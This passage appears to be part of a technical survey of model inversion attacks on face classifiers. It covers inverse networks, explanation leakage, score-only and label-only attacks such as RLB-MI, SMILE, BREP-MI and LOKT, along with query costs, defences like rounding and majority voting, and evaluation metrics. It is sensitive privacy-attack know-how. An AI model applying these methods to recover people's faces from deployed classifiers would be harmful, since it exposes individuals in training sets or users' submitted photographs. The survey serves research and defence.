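$$\hat{g} = \arg\min_{g}\; \mathbb{E}_{a}\Big[\,\big\lVert g\big(\text{trunc}_m(f(a))\big) - a \big\rVert^2\,\Big]$$

where $a$ is a public photograph. Without this step, the network would learn from full lists and then receive one with 520 zeros in it, which is unlike anything in its training.

Yang and colleagues also found that confidence scores are a poor input, because softmax squeezes the logits into the range from 0 to 1. They undo most of this with a logarithm:

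$$z = \log f(a) + c$$

where $c$ is a constant that the network learns during training. Take the earlier example of three people with logits of 5, 2 and 1, whose confidence scores are 93.6, 4.7 and 1.7 per cent. The logarithms of those scores are −0.07, −3.07 and −4.07, so the gaps of 3 and 1 between the logits have returned. Adding 5.07 restores the logits exactly. The right constant differs from image to image, so a single learned value recovers the gaps but not always the overall level. (Truncated scores have no logarithm, so in practice they need a small stand-in value.)

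Taking logarithms magnifies the differences between small scores. Suppose the classifier gives photographs of two strangers scores of 0.001 and 0.00001 for person 340. The probabilities are almost the same, but their natural logarithms differ by 4.6. If face classifiers behave like AlexNet, these differences contain much of the information that distinguishes one photograph from another.

### Why the reconstructions are averages

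Suppose three public faces get the same output, and one particular pixel is 0.2, 0.4 and 0.9 in them. The inverse network sees the same input all three times, so it has to give the same answer $v$ each time. Its total squared error on that pixel is

$$(v-0.2)^2 + (v-0.4)^2 + (v-0.9)^2$$

This is smallest at the average, $v = 0.5$, where it comes to 0.26. Copying the second face exactly would be worse, at 0.29, even though 0.4 is a value that one of the faces really has and 0.5 isn't. The same holds for every pixel, so the best possible inverse network returns

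$$\hat{g}(s) = \mathbb{E}\big[a \mid f(a) = s\big]$$

the average of all public faces with output $s$. Dosovitskiy and Brox call this the expected pre-image. Features that all of those faces share stay sharp, and features that differ blur together. If one of the three wears glasses, the average has a faint trace of them. Two photographs will rarely have exactly the same 530 scores, but a network that generalises also blends photographs with similar scores.

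Squared error also penalises small shifts heavily. Dosovitskiy and Brox give the example of a pattern of black and white stripes. Shifting the stripes by one stripe's width produces an image twice as far from the original as a plain grey image is, although the shifted stripes look far more like the original. A network that can't determine where an edge belongs therefore gets a lower error by leaving it out.

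Their 2016 decoder added two more terms to the pixel error. One compares the features that another network computes from the two images, so a slightly shifted texture adds little to the error. The other comes from a discriminator and rewards realistic images, as in GMI. The results were much sharper, but the added sharpness didn't recover lost information. With only the discriminator and the pixel error, the decoder produced crisp pictures of objects that weren't in the original, because any realistic image that roughly fits the blur will satisfy both terms. On the last layer, the full method had a slightly higher pixel error than the blurry 2015 decoder, 63 per cent against 58. Yang and colleagues used only squared error and left such additions to future work.

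The network could also return many possible images instead of their average. *Inverting Supervised Representations with Autoregressive Neural Density Models* (Nash, Kushman and Williams, 2018) models the whole distribution of inputs that fit an output. Dosovitskiy and Brox point out that adding random noise to the decoder's input isn't enough, because the training data has only one image for each output and nothing rewards the network for producing others.

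### One face for each class

The same method gives a class-representative image if the attacker sets $m$ to 1. During training, the inverse network then receives only the highest score for each public face, in the position of the person the classifier predicted. After training, the attacker inputs a one-hot vector, with a 1 for the target and 0 for everybody else, and the network outputs a face. Repeating this for all 530 positions gives a face for every person in the classifier's training set.

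The attacker doesn't need to know how many people the classifier can identify. Yang and colleagues counted the different classes that the classifier returned for the CelebA faces and got 530, the correct number.

By the averaging argument, the face for person 217 is roughly a blend of the strangers whom the classifier most confidently mistakes for person 217. The CelebA faces average about 369 per class, and only some will have high scores. The blend can resemble person 217 only because the strangers were chosen by the features the classifier uses to recognise that person, and because their other features partly cancel out. The blend would not show a scar that the classifier ignores.

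This would also explain why the recovered faces always look straight ahead, as Yang and colleagues noticed, although the private photographs vary in angle, expression and lighting. Most of the public faces were frontal, and an average of faces turned slightly left and slightly right is roughly frontal too.

On the same classifier, MI-Face produced nothing recognisable as a face, and an inverse network trained without truncation also failed. The network trained with truncation produced clear faces with distinct eyes, noses and beards. Yang and colleagues judged these results by eye, so the comparison does not show how often someone could identify the right person from them.

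### Which public images, and how many scores

Yang and colleagues tried three sources of public images for training the inverse network to rebuild individual photographs. In the first test, the classifier trained on half of FaceScrub and the inverse network on the other half, which has different photographs of the same 530 people. In the second, the inverse network trained on CelebA, and in the third on CIFAR-10, which has pictures of things like aeroplanes, cats and trucks.

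The more closely the public images resembled the private ones, the better the reconstructions were. The network reconstructed recognisable faces of people it had never seen when trained on CelebA, but it did poorly when trained on CIFAR-10, probably because a face classifier finds few useful features in a picture of a truck, so its scores contain little information about the truck. The first test overstates the attack's success, at least on photographs held back from the classifier, because the inverse network appears to have trained on those photographs.

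A stricter test of unfamiliar classes used handwritten digits. The classifier was trained on five of the digits and the inverse network on the other five. The inverse network still drew 5, 6, 7 and 9 fairly accurately, although none of them were in its training data. In a similar test, GMI tended to turn a "0" into a "6", but it received only the class, whereas this inverse network received all the classifier's scores for one real digit.

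The number of scores mostly affected the detail in the reconstructions. Yang and colleagues gave the attacker the top 10, 50, 100 or all 530 scores, and retrained the inverse network for each. The faces were recognisable in every case, but with few scores they looked more like a generic picture of the person. For one photograph taken from the side, the reconstruction was frontal with 10 or 50 scores and turned to the side with 100, so the scores below the top 50 evidently contained information about the pose. Reducing the number of people the classifier could recognise from 530 to 100, 50 or 10 had a similar effect.

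### A developer who trains both networks

The attacker could also be the classifier's developer. Someone who sells a face classifier and later obtains its users' scores can design it to leak information about their photographs. For this case, Yang and colleagues trained the classifier and the inverse network together, adding the inverse network's reconstruction error to the classifier's ordinary loss. This trains the classifier to put more information about the photograph into its scores.

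| Training method | Classifier accuracy | Reconstruction loss on test photographs |
|---|---|---|
| FaceScrub, classifier first | 78.3% | 0.1072 |
| FaceScrub, both together | 76.8% | 0.0085 |
| FaceScrub, classifier first, with CelebA added for the inverse network | 78.3% | 0.0083 |
| Digits, classifier first | 99.4% | 0.3120 |
| Digits, both together | 99.2% | 0.0197 |

The classifier was less accurate here than the 85.7 per cent reported earlier because it trained on half of FaceScrub instead of 80 per cent. Joint training cut the loss to about a twelfth and lowered accuracy by 1.5 percentage points, a drop that a customer might not notice.

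But the third row makes joint training look unnecessary. With CelebA added, the inverse network had about nine times as many training photographs, and it did just as well against an unmodified classifier. So the ordinary scores contained enough information, and the first inverse network hadn't learned to use it. That network had trained only on the classifier's own training photographs, for which the scores are probably more confident than for new ones.

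The digits also suggest that the starting point was weak. If the loss is an average per pixel, a plain mid-grey square has a loss of at most 0.25, because no pixel is more than 0.5 away from mid-grey. The separately trained network did worse, at 0.3120.

### Faces that a classifier can recognise

Reconstructions that look good to people can still fail when tested with a classifier. Kahla and colleagues later tested Yang and colleagues' method and found an attack accuracy of under 2 per cent, according to *Boosting Model Inversion Attacks with Adversarial Examples* (Zhou, Zhu and colleagues, 2023; not the team that wrote the survey).

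They blame squared error. Suppose a photograph is the sum of two parts, one with the details that identify the person and one with everything else, such as lighting and background. The second part usually varies more from pixel to pixel. If a network picks a pixel's value at random from the right distribution, with standard deviation $\sigma$, its expected squared error is $2\sigma^2$. With $\sigma = 0.1$ for the identifying details and 0.3 for everything else, the expected errors are 0.02 and 0.18. Getting a pixel right in the second part therefore reduces the error nine times as much, so training concentrates on that part.

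Zhou and colleagues present this as a proof, but the argument assumes that the two parts separate cleanly and that the network can get only a fixed number of pixels exactly right. It still shows why a reconstruction can have a low pixel error and lose the person's identity. Averaging over strangers probably contributes as well.

Their first remedy is a second term in the loss:

$$L = \lVert \hat{a} - a \rVert^2 + \lambda\, \text{CE}\big(f'(\hat{a}),\, f(a)\big)$$

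Here $\hat{a}$ is the reconstruction of the public face $a$, and CE is the cross-entropy, which is low when the two lists of scores agree. The attacker can't compute gradients through the target classifier $f$, so they replace it with a shadow model $f'$ trained to imitate it. Training the shadow model needs no further queries because it uses scores the attacker has already collected.

The second remedy adds adversarial examples, which are photographs changed slightly to alter the classifier's answer. The classifier has no correct class for a stranger, and even random noise often changes which class scores highest. Zhou and colleagues therefore try to replace the whole set of people with the highest scores, such as the top three. They add a small random pattern to the photograph, or subtract it, and keep the change if it lowers the average score for those three people. They repeat this until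 none of them remains in the top three.

The inverse network then trains on both versions of the photograph, each paired with its own scores. The two versions look almost the same but have very different scores, so the network has to learn which small details the classifier responds to.

Zhou and colleagues report a large improvement in attack accuracy in tests on 100 people from FaceScrub, using images of 100 others as the public images. Their evaluator had a different design from the shadow model, to avoid rewarding faces that score well only on the shadow model. This may not be enough, because adversarial examples made for one classifier often fool others. An inverse network could learn to add patterns that classifiers associate with a person, without making the face look more like that person.

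### When the service explains its answer

Some services return an explanation with each result, often a saliency map that highlights the parts of the image that most affected the prediction. In *Exploiting Explanations for Model Inversion Attacks*, Zhao, Zhang and colleagues (2021) gave these maps to the inverse network along with the scores. In their main example, the classifier sorts faces into six emotions, and the attacker tries to identify the person in a photograph from the classifier's output.

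Six scores say very little about identity, and the reconstructions from scores alone looked similar for different people. A saliency map adds much more. One common kind, Grad-CAM, is a weighted sum of the feature maps in the classifier's last convolutional layer:

$$E = \text{ReLU}\Big(\sum_k \alpha_k A^k\Big)$$

$A^k$ is a grid showing where in the image the classifier found feature $k$, $\alpha_k$ measures how much that feature affects the class, and ReLU sets negative values to zero. In these tests the map had 16×16 cells, so the attacker got 256 numbers arranged like a picture of the face. Zhao and colleagues used small classifiers to keep the maps this large. Deeper networks usually give coarser maps, which may leak less.

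The inverse network worked best when it kept the map's layout. Flattening the map into a list improved the results least. Using a U-Net, which shrinks the map and expands it again with shortcuts that carry fine detail across, improved them more, and combining the two methods improved them most.

Grad-CAM increased attack accuracy by up to 33 times on the emotion classifier. Accuracy can't exceed 100 per cent, so the attack with scores alone must have been right at most 3 per cent of the time. Maps for all six emotions raised the factor to 39, and the separate feature maps behind them raised it to 42. On a CelebA classifier that identifies people, where the scores already say a lot about identity, the factor was only 2.4. (Zhou and colleagues write that the method can't be used on classifiers that identify people, but this test did so.)

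How much leaked also depended on the type of explanation. Maps of the gradient alone leaked less than Grad-CAM. Maps of the gradient multiplied by the image leaked the most, giving the attacker a distorted copy of the photograph.

The attacker had an advantage in the identity tests. Zhao and colleagues tested the target classifier on the attacker's half of the data, so that half must have included the same people as the classifier's training data. Explanations still helped, though less, when the attack network was trained on a different dataset.

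Zhao and colleagues also attacked classifiers that give no explanations. The attacker trains a substitute classifier, computes its saliency maps and trains a network to predict those maps from the target classifier's scores. The inverse network then uses the predicted map, which improved results by up to 2.15 times. A map predicted from the scores can't add information about the photograph, so the gain must come from helping the inverse network make better use of the scores.

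*SoK* (2026), a review of privacy attacks that use explanations, points out that several such attacks rebuild the photograph a user submitted, not the training data. These attacks threaten the service's users, who may never have been in its training set.

### Generators that need no public images

The attacker can also train a network by starting from a classifier output instead of a photograph. Yang and colleagues pass a photograph through the classifier and train the inverse network to reconstruct it from the output. In *Network Inversion and Its Applications*, Suhail, Tang and Sethi (2024) start with a desired output and train a generator to produce an image for which the classifier gives that output. This method needs no photographs, but training the generator requires gradients from the classifier, so the attacker needs white-box access.

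For a classifier with ten classes, the generator receives a latent code and a random list of ten probabilities. The class with the highest probability is the one the image should belong to. Its loss has four terms:

$$L = \alpha L_{\text{KL}} + \beta L_{\text{CE}} + \gamma L_{\text{cos}} + \delta L_{\text{ortho}}$$

The first two loss terms favour images for which the classifier predicts the right class and gives an output that matches the list. Alone, they could lead the generator to produce the same successful image repeatedly, so the other two terms penalise similarity between the generated images' features.

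The classifier assigned more than 95 per cent of the images to the desired class, but they looked nothing like the training data. Pixel search has the same problem on deep networks, because nothing in the loss favours realistic images.

Suhail and Sethi (2024), in *Network Inversion for Training-Like Data Reconstruction*, tried to get closer to the training data by using differences in how classifiers respond to it. A classifier should be more confident on its training images than on others, its output should change less when those images change slightly, and the loss on them should have a smaller gradient with respect to the weights. Suhail and Sethi trained the generator to produce images with these properties, and penalised noise and pixel values outside the normal range.

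The tests of this method used digits, house numbers, clothing and CIFAR-10, not faces. A larger generator alone would not be enough to extend it to faces, because the method inserts a grid with one row and one column for each class while the image is still small. Ten classes need a 10×10 grid, which fits inside a 28×28 image, but 530 people would need a 530×530 grid, far larger than the face images in most of these attacks.

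This approach may not require white-box access. *Robust Privacy* (2026) lists an earlier attack that uses only confidence scores and trains the generator together with a surrogate for the classifier.

### Training-based attacks since 2025

Recent work on attacking image classifiers has mostly developed search by optimisation rather than inverse networks. A table in the survey by Zhou and colleagues compares 19 attacks from 2015 to 2026, and only two, by Yang and colleagues (2019) and Zhao and colleagues (2021), use a learned inverse network. The table is selective and leaves out the work with adversarial examples, but the imbalance is clear. In 2026, Wang and Luan still used Dosovitskiy and Brox's decoder as their example of the inverse-network approach.

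Later attacks use variations of this idea. *On the Relationship between Model Quantization and Model Inversion Attacks* (2026) describes an attack for classifiers that return only labels. It estimates the missing confidence scores and trains an inverse network on the estimates. Another recent method trains a diffusion model with the classifier's predicted labels as input. PLG-MI and Diff-MI also train a network to generate a face from a person's class label, then finish with a search.

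Decoders also remain common in attacks on split inference, where a phone runs the first layers of a network and sends the features to a server. The survey describes several attacks in which the server trains a decoder to reconstruct the user's image from those features. This setting is closer to the original AlexNet experiments, where images reconstructed from earlier layers were much more faithful than those reconstructed from the class outputs.

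### Comparing the costs

Yang and colleagues took their speeds for the two families from Mahendran and Vedaldi's search and the AlexNet decoder. The StyleGAN figures below are for Plug & Play, which produces 200 candidate faces per person and ran on newer hardware.

| Method | Access to the classifier | Work before the first image | Time per image |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pixel search | Weights | None | About 6 seconds |
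| Search with a ready-made StyleGAN | Weights | Scoring 2,000 to 5,000 random faces | About 1.5 seconds, or 5 minutes per person |
| Inverse network | Scores | One query per public photograph (195,727 with CelebA), then training | About 5 milliseconds |
| Generator without public images | Weights | Training against the classifier | One pass |

If collecting the scores and training the inverse network takes a day, the attacker saves time over a search at six seconds per image only after about 14,400 images. The same search would take 53 minutes to produce one image for each class in a classifier of 530 people. The inverse network's speed therefore matters mainly for rebuilding large numbers of submitted photographs from leaked scores. For class-representative images, its more useful advantage is that it doesn't need the classifier's weights.

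An inverse network can also be trained when the function it reverses has no gradient. Dosovitskiy and Brox used their decoders on older image descriptors of this kind. In *On the Relationship between Model Quantization and Model Inversion Attacks*, converting palm classifiers to 8-bit integers blocked the gradients that the original PLG-MI attack needs. An inverse network doesn't use those gradients, so the conversion wouldn't stop it in the same way, although coarser scores might still make its images worse.

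The survey by Zhou and colleagues concludes that neither family is always stronger, and that a fair comparison must consider access, queries and training as well as the result. When the attacker has the weights, though, published results strongly favour search for producing a chosen person's face. The best searches exceed 90 per cent attack accuracy, while the figure cited for Yang and colleagues' inverse network is below 2 per cent. The differences between the tests are probably too small to explain the gap.

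## Attacks that see only confidence scores or labels

Inverse networks need only confidence scores, but most of the more accurate searches follow the classifier's gradient, which an attacker can't compute without the weights. In 2015, Fredrikson and colleagues tried the most direct substitute, estimating the gradient from the scores.

### Measuring the gradient one pixel at a time

The attacker submits the image with one pixel slightly brighter, then with the same pixel slightly darker, and compares the target's two scores:

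$$\frac{\partial f_k}{\partial x_i} \approx \frac{f_k(x + h e_i) - f_k(x - h e_i)}{2h}$$

Here $h$ is the small change in brightness and $e_i$ selects pixel $i$. Each gradient estimate takes two queries per pixel, or about 20,600 queries for a photograph of 10,304 pixels.

Softmax regression needs only five or six steps. Each face took about a minute and looked identical to the one made with exact gradients. The two larger models need thousands of steps. Fredrikson and colleagues estimated that a single face would take 50 to 80 days at 70 milliseconds per query, or roughly 64 million queries for the multilayer perceptron and 97 million for the autoencoder.

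They also tested a simple defence, rounding the scores from softmax regression. With scores rounded to the nearest 0.05, the attack produced nothing recognisable, and at 0.1 it produced no image at all. If a blank image scores 0.025 for each of the 40 people, rounding to the nearest 0.1 turns every score into zero. Changing one pixel slightly leaves the rounded scores at zero, so the estimated gradient is zero and the search never starts.

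Fredrikson and colleagues didn't test an attack adapted to rounding, such as one that changes many pixels at once so that the score moves too far for rounding to hide. Later attacks work even when a service returns only a name, a case in which Fredrikson and colleagues had written that inversion "would seem impossible". Since a rounded score normally comes with a name, rounding can't stop those attacks.

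### Searching a few hundred numbers

A generator cuts the number of queries needed to estimate a gradient from 24,576 for a 64×64 colour image to 200 for a latent code of 100 numbers. The main score-only attacks try out codes and use the scores to choose which codes to try next, without estimating gradients.

MIRROR, the StyleGAN attack by An and colleagues, has a version that uses a genetic search. A genetic search keeps a population of codes, discards those with low scores, and combines and randomly alters the rest to make the next generation. Li, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *From Head to Tail*, put the cost at 100,000 queries for a first batch of random faces, which serves every target, and another 20,000 for each target. (This is a different team from the one behind Diff-MI.)

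Han, Choi and colleagues (2023), in *Reinforcement Learning-Based Black-Box Model Inversion Attacks*, train a small network, the policy, to propose good codes. In their attack, RLB-MI, each attempt starts from a random code $s$. The policy proposes another code $a$, and the search moves towards it:

$$s' = \alpha s + (1-\alpha)\,a$$

The policy then receives a reward based on the classifier's scores for the two resulting faces:

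$$2\log f_k(G(s')) + 2\log f_k(G(a)) + 8\log \max\Big(\epsilon,\; f_k(G(s')) - \max_{j\neq k} f_j(G(s'))\Big)$$

The last term favours faces for which the target scores well above its closest rival, and the tiny number $\epsilon$ keeps the logarithm defined when the target scores below the rival. This term is −9.6 if the target scores 0.6 and the rival 0.3, and −2.9 if they score 0.8 and 0.1. Over 40,000 attempts, the policy learns to propose codes that earn higher rewards. The attacker has to train a new policy for each target.

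Li and colleagues count 80,000 queries per target, two for each attempt. But Han and colleagues set $\alpha$ to zero in their main tests, which makes $s'$ and $a$ the same code, so one query per attempt would have been enough. Higher values of $\alpha$ gave more varied faces and lower accuracy.

Han and colleagues compared the attacks on CelebA classifiers of 1,000 people, with 64×64 images:

| Attack | Access | VGG16 | ResNet-152 | face.evoLVe |
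|---|---|---|---|---|
| GMI | Weights | 19% | 30% | 25% |
| KEDMI | Weights | 70% | 77% | 74% |
| MIRROR, genetic search | Scores | 41% | 57% | 53% |
| RLB-MI | Scores | 66% | 80% | 79% |

RLB-MI beat KEDMI on two of the three classifiers without using gradients. This is probably due more to a weakness in KEDMI's loss function than to gradients being of little use, because later white-box attacks exceeded 90 per cent on the same kinds of classifier.

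More queries didn't always help RLB-MI. Against a classifier trained to recognise 50 people, accuracy peaked at 25,000 attempts and then fell, which Han and colleagues attributed to overfitting. With 200 people, accuracy peaked at 36,000 attempts. An attacker has no evaluator to measure this accuracy, so couldn't tell when to stop. A later attack, *PPO-MI* (2025), uses a different reinforcement-learning algorithm and reports needing fewer queries.

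### A rough copy first, then a short search

Li and colleagues cut the number of queries much further with an attack called SMILE. They tested it on publicly downloadable face classifiers with thousands of classes instead of the usual 1,000 or fewer.

When a classifier covers thousands of people, random faces are a poor way to learn about any particular person. Li and colleagues gave 20,000 generated faces to a ResNet-50 trained on 8,631 people. The model never predicted about 66 per cent of those people, while it predicted a few very often. Doubling the number of faces hardly changed this, because the model assigned most of the extra faces to the same people as before.

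SMILE uses only 2,500 generated faces. The attacker records all the target classifier's scores for each face and trains a surrogate, a local copy of the target, to reproduce them. The surrogate starts as a face recogniser trained on a different dataset, and the attacker retrains only its last two layers. It has three versions of those layers, and training penalises them for agreeing too closely. Training also gives more weight to faces matched to people who seldom appear among the ten highest scores. Because every face produces a score for every person, the surrogate can learn something about nearly everyone, even people who never score highest.

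The attacker then runs the gradient version of MIRROR on the surrogate and uses the result to start a search on the real classifier. Over about 1,000 queries, the search repeatedly alters the code and keeps changes that raise the score.

The surrogate is a poor classifier. For the ResNet-50, it correctly classified only 9 per cent of the private photographs with a CelebA generator and 20 per cent with an FFHQ one. But guessing would be right about 0.01 per cent of the time, so the surrogate still gives the search a much better start than a random face would.

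In this table, the two accuracy figures in each cell are for two different generators:

| Attack | Queries for one target | Queries for 50 targets | VGG16, 2,622 people | ResNet-50, 8,631 people | SphereFace, 10,575 people |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MIRROR, genetic search | 120,000 | 1.1 million | 59%, 59% | 24%, 45% | 16%, 22% |
| RLB-MI | 80,000 | 4 million | 71%, 67% | 43%, 63% | 0%, 16% |
| SMILE | 3,500 | 52,500 | 71%, 81% | 44%, 69% | 39%, 48% |

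All the figures for MIRROR and RLB-MI are multiples of 1/49, so there were apparently only 49 targets, each accounting for about two percentage points. SMILE's lead over RLB-MI on the ResNet-50 with the first generator is smaller than that. Its saving in queries is much more certain. At a tenth of a cent per query, which Li and colleagues give as a typical minimum price for commercial face recognition, attacking one target would cost $3.50 with SMILE and $80 with RLB-MI.

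RLB-MI's scores may also be too high. Li and colleagues found badly distorted images among its results that the evaluator assigned to the target with high confidence. SMILE has an advantage because it uses a ready-made recogniser as its surrogate. The recogniser was trained on a different collection, but public face collections can include some of the same well-known people. A surrogate that had already seen the target would make the attack look better than it is.

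With access to the weights, Plug & Play reached 98 to 100 per cent on the first two classifiers, so gradients still helped a great deal there. On SphereFace it reached only 57 and 59 per cent.

### Moving away from the boundary

Kahla, Chen and colleagues (2022), in *Label-Only Model Inversion Attacks via Boundary Repulsion*, use only labels to estimate how far a code is from the edge of the target's region, the set of codes whose faces the classifier labels as the target. They assume that codes deep inside the region give the best likenesses.

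Their attack, BREP-MI, starts with a random code that already gets the target's name. It picks 32 random points on a sphere around that code and queries the face at each one. Points that get a different name show where the boundary is near, so the search moves the other way:

$$z \leftarrow z + \frac{\eta}{N}\sum_{n=1}^{N} \Phi(z + R u_n)\,u_n$$

Here $R$ is the sphere's radius, $u_n$ is a random direction and $\eta$ sets the step size. $\Phi$ is 0 if the classifier labels the face as the target and −1 if it doesn't. Suppose a code has two numbers, and the attacker tests one point on each side of it, one above and one below. If only the point on the right gets another label, the sum is $(-1, 0)$ and the code moves left. If the point above also gets another label, the code moves left and down.

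When the classifier labels all 32 points as the target, the attack enlarges the sphere by 30 per cent and continues. It stops after 1,000 steps without enlarging the sphere. For a linear classifier, Kahla and colleagues prove that the average direction approaches the true gradient as the radius grows. For a deep network, the estimate gets worse again once the sphere is too large.

Their results on 300 people from CelebA follow this pattern. Codes with a sphere of radius 2 produced the right person 23 per cent of the time, according to the evaluator. This rose to 80 per cent at a radius of 12.6, then fell to 70 per cent at 16.3, a radius that only a fifth of the targets reached. These results support, up to a point, the assumption about the middle of the region. The assumption would probably fail in a search over pixels, where most of a class's region contains static.

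BREP-MI's overall accuracy was 76 per cent on face.evoLVe, 72 on ResNet-152 and 63 on VGG16. KEDMI, which uses the classifier's weights, reached 82, 83 and 69. When the public faces came from FFHQ instead of CelebA, BREP-MI's accuracy on face.evoLVe fell to 46 per cent. In Han and colleagues' tests, BREP-MI also beat MIRROR's genetic search on all three CelebA classifiers, despite having less information.

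Kahla and colleagues report that their attack needs 10,000 to 16,000 queries per person. This figure probably counts queries only up to the point where accuracy levels off, because the stopping rule alone uses 32,000. A later count put the whole attack on a CelebA classifier at about 18 million queries, or 60,000 per person if it covered the same 300 people.

### Training a substitute from labels

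That count comes from *Label-Only Model Inversion Attacks via Knowledge Transfer* (Nguyen, Chandrasegaran and colleagues, 2023). Their attack, LOKT, uses the target model's labels to train a substitute classifier, then inverts the substitute using gradients.

Training a substitute on public photographs labelled by the target classifier worked badly. Some people in the private training set resemble few of the public faces, so few photographs receive their labels. A KEDMI attack on such a substitute reached 6 per cent accuracy, or 10 per cent after the researchers balanced the classes.

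LOKT makes its own examples with a conditional generator. The generator produces a face that is meant to belong to person $y$, and the target classifier returns a name $\tilde{y}$, which may be different. The discriminator has two tasks, to tell generated faces from public photographs and to predict $\tilde{y}$:

$$L = -\mathbb{E}\big[\log P(\text{real} \mid a)\big] - \mathbb{E}\big[\log P(\text{fake} \mid G(z,y))\big] - \mathbb{E}\big[\log P(\tilde{y} \mid G(z,y))\big]$$

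where $a$ is a public photograph. The generator trains to pass as real and to make the discriminator predict $y$. As it improves, it produces more faces for people who had few, which gives the discriminator better examples to learn from. The same KEDMI attack reached 42 per cent on this discriminator.

A substitute can learn from names alone which faces deserve a high score. Nguyen and colleagues explain this by the order in which networks learn. Faces that clearly fit a person's pattern are easy to learn, so the substitute becomes confident about them first, and the target classifier tends to be confident about the same faces. In their measurements, few faces that scored high on the substitute scored low on the target.

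For the full attack, they labelled another 500,000 generated faces, trained three more substitutes on them, and attacked all three with PLG-MI. Accuracy was 94 per cent on face.evoLVe and 92 per cent on ResNet-152, compared with 74 and 71 per cent for BREP-MI in the same tests. With public faces from FFHQ, accuracy on face.evoLVe was 62 per cent, compared with 43 per cent for BREP-MI. An attack that uses only labels can therefore do better than RLB-MI did with confidence scores on similar classifiers, so the approach matters at least as much as the amount of information in each answer.

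LOKT used 12.7 million queries, about 30 per cent fewer than BREP-MI. It uses them all to train the substitutes, so attacking another person takes no further queries. BREP-MI needs new queries for each person. At 60,000 per person, it would use fewer queries than LOKT for up to about 210 people.

Other label-only attacks train a network to produce the face directly. In *Label-only Model Inversion Attack*, Ye, Zhu and colleagues (2022) train an inverse network. They use the classifier's error rate to work out how far a set of images is from the decision boundary, and estimate the missing confidence scores from that distance. *Unstoppable Attack* (2023) trains a diffusion model on public images, with the classifier's predicted name for each image as an extra input. The attacker then enters random noise and the target's name, and the model generates a face without any search. A setting called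 guidance strength controls how strongly the name affects the result.

The diffusion attack needs only one label per public image, and the paper reports more accurate and realistic results than earlier generators. But the model learns what strangers whom the classifier labels as the target look like, and the attack doesn't check the generated face against the classifier afterwards. The attack also depends on the classifier giving that label to some public images.

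### Which restrictions on the output help

Zhou and colleagues conclude that attackers with less access need extra queries, stronger priors or surrogate models. Withholding confidence scores has created these extra needs but done little else to prevent attacks on classifiers of up to 1,000 people. Using only labels, LOKT exceeds 90 per cent attack accuracy on some of these classifiers.

Withholding scores may protect many people on much larger classifiers. BREP-MI must start from a face that the classifier already labels as the target, and LOKT needs examples for each person. Li and colleagues generated 40,000 faces but found no match for more than half of the 8,631 people. They considered a label-only attack on every person infeasible in that setting.

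The protection is uneven, though, because some people are easier to target whichever public faces the attacker uses. Li and colleagues listed the 300 people to whom the classifier assigned the most faces from a CelebA generator, and made the same list for an FFHQ generator. The lists had 63 people in common, compared with about ten expected by chance.

A query limit would block BREP-MI and LOKT more easily than SMILE, which needs 3,500 queries for one person. Li and colleagues also point out that a search sends many similar faces in a row, which a service could detect.

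*Robust Privacy* proposes changing how the service chooses the name it returns. The service makes many copies of the submitted image, adds different random noise to each, and returns the name that the classifier gives most often:

$$g(x) = \arg\max_c \Pr\big[h(x+\xi) = c\big], \qquad \xi \sim \mathcal{N}(0, \sigma^2 I)$$

Here $h$ is the original classifier and $\sigma$ is the amount of noise. The defence aims to give the same answer for all images close to $x$, so that an attacker learns nothing from small changes to the image. The paper tested it against BREP-MI on 100 of the 1,000 people in a face classifier, using 100 noisy copies per query. It also compared two other defences: randomised response, which sometimes returns a wrong name on purpose, and DP-SGD, which adds noise during training.

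| Defence | Classifier accuracy | BREP-MI attack accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| None | 100% | 73% |
| Majority vote, σ = 0.03 | 100% | 44% |
| Majority vote, σ = 0.05 | 98.4% | 21% |
| Majority vote, σ = 0.08 | 81.6% | 8% |
| Randomised response | 95.4% | 71% |
| DP-SGD, less noise | 97.3% | 44% |
| DP-SGD, more noise | 61.7% | 17% |

At σ = 0.1, attack accuracy fell to 4 per cent, the strongest result here for any output restriction against a label-only attack on faces. But the defence may reduce the classifier's accuracy more than the table shows. The undefended classifier got all 1,000 test images right, whereas Han and colleagues' face.evoLVe classifier scored 89 per cent on new photographs. The test images were probably ones the classifier already handled easily, and noise could cause more errors on harder ones. Each query also takes 100 times as much computation.

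The paper attributes the drop to the majority vote, which makes the answer provably constant within a certain distance of the image and so leaves BREP-MI with no direction to follow. With 100 copies and σ = 0.05, however, the largest distance the method can guarantee at the paper's 99 per cent confidence level is about 0.085. If pixel values run from 0 to 1, this equals changing a single pixel by 8.5 per cent of its range. BREP-MI compares visibly different faces, which are much further apart, so the guarantee can't account for most of the drop. Perhaps the noise shrinks or shifts the region of codes labelled as the target, in which case an attack with different settings might recover some of the lost accuracy.

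Majority voting may also be less effective against LOKT, though *Robust Privacy* didn't test this. In a separate test on CIFAR-10, the paper used a label-only method to train a copy of a protected classifier. The copy got worse mainly when the protected classifier did, because the vote hides fine detail around each image but not the overall pattern of answers. LOKT's substitutes learn from that overall pattern.

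## How a recovered face is judged to be the right person

Researchers measured most of the success rates so far with an evaluator trained on the private photographs. Zhou and colleagues point out that researchers use those photographs only to score the results, not during the attack.

Evaluation classifiers are accurate on real photographs. The Inception-v3 networks that Smith and colleagues used correctly identified 96.9 per cent of the test photographs from FaceScrub and 91.2 per cent of those from CelebA. But they may be less accurate on reconstructions, which a search has adjusted to score well on another classifier.

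### What the usual metrics measure

The attack accuracy used so far is top-1 accuracy. Top-5 accuracy counts a reconstruction as a success if the target is among the evaluator's five highest-scoring identities. On an undefended FaceScrub classifier, Smith and colleagues got 82 per cent top-1 accuracy and 96 per cent top-5 accuracy for the same images.

With either measure, an evaluator that covers 530 people has to choose one of them, even if the face looks like none of them. Face-recognition systems that may encounter strangers usually reject a match if the confidence score is too low, as *Confidently Wrong* explains. An evaluator could do the same, but a cut-off isn't a complete solution, because the paper also shows that some classifiers defended against inversion give strangers' faces near-certain scores.

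Another common metric compares the reconstruction with the target's photographs, using the features of a general face recogniser, usually FaceNet:

$$d(\hat{x}) = \min_{x \in X_k} \lVert \phi(\hat{x}) - \phi(x) \rVert_2$$

Here $X_k$ is the set of the target's private photographs and $\phi$ gives the recogniser's features. FaceNet learned to compare faces in general, so it is less likely than the evaluator to share the target classifier's quirks. But the distance has no natural threshold for deciding whether a recovered face is a likeness.

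In *Reducing Information Dependency Does Not Cause Training Data Privacy*, Torp, Smith and Breuer (2026) trained a ResNet-152 on photographs with randomly shuffled names. It memorised nearly all the training labels, but its accuracy on new photographs was 0.1 per cent. Attacking this classifier gave a distance of 1.249, compared with 0.768 for a classifier with the correct names. A distance near 1.25 therefore means the attack recovered almost nothing about the person. A low distance is harder to interpret, because only the nearest photograph counts and it may not be typical.

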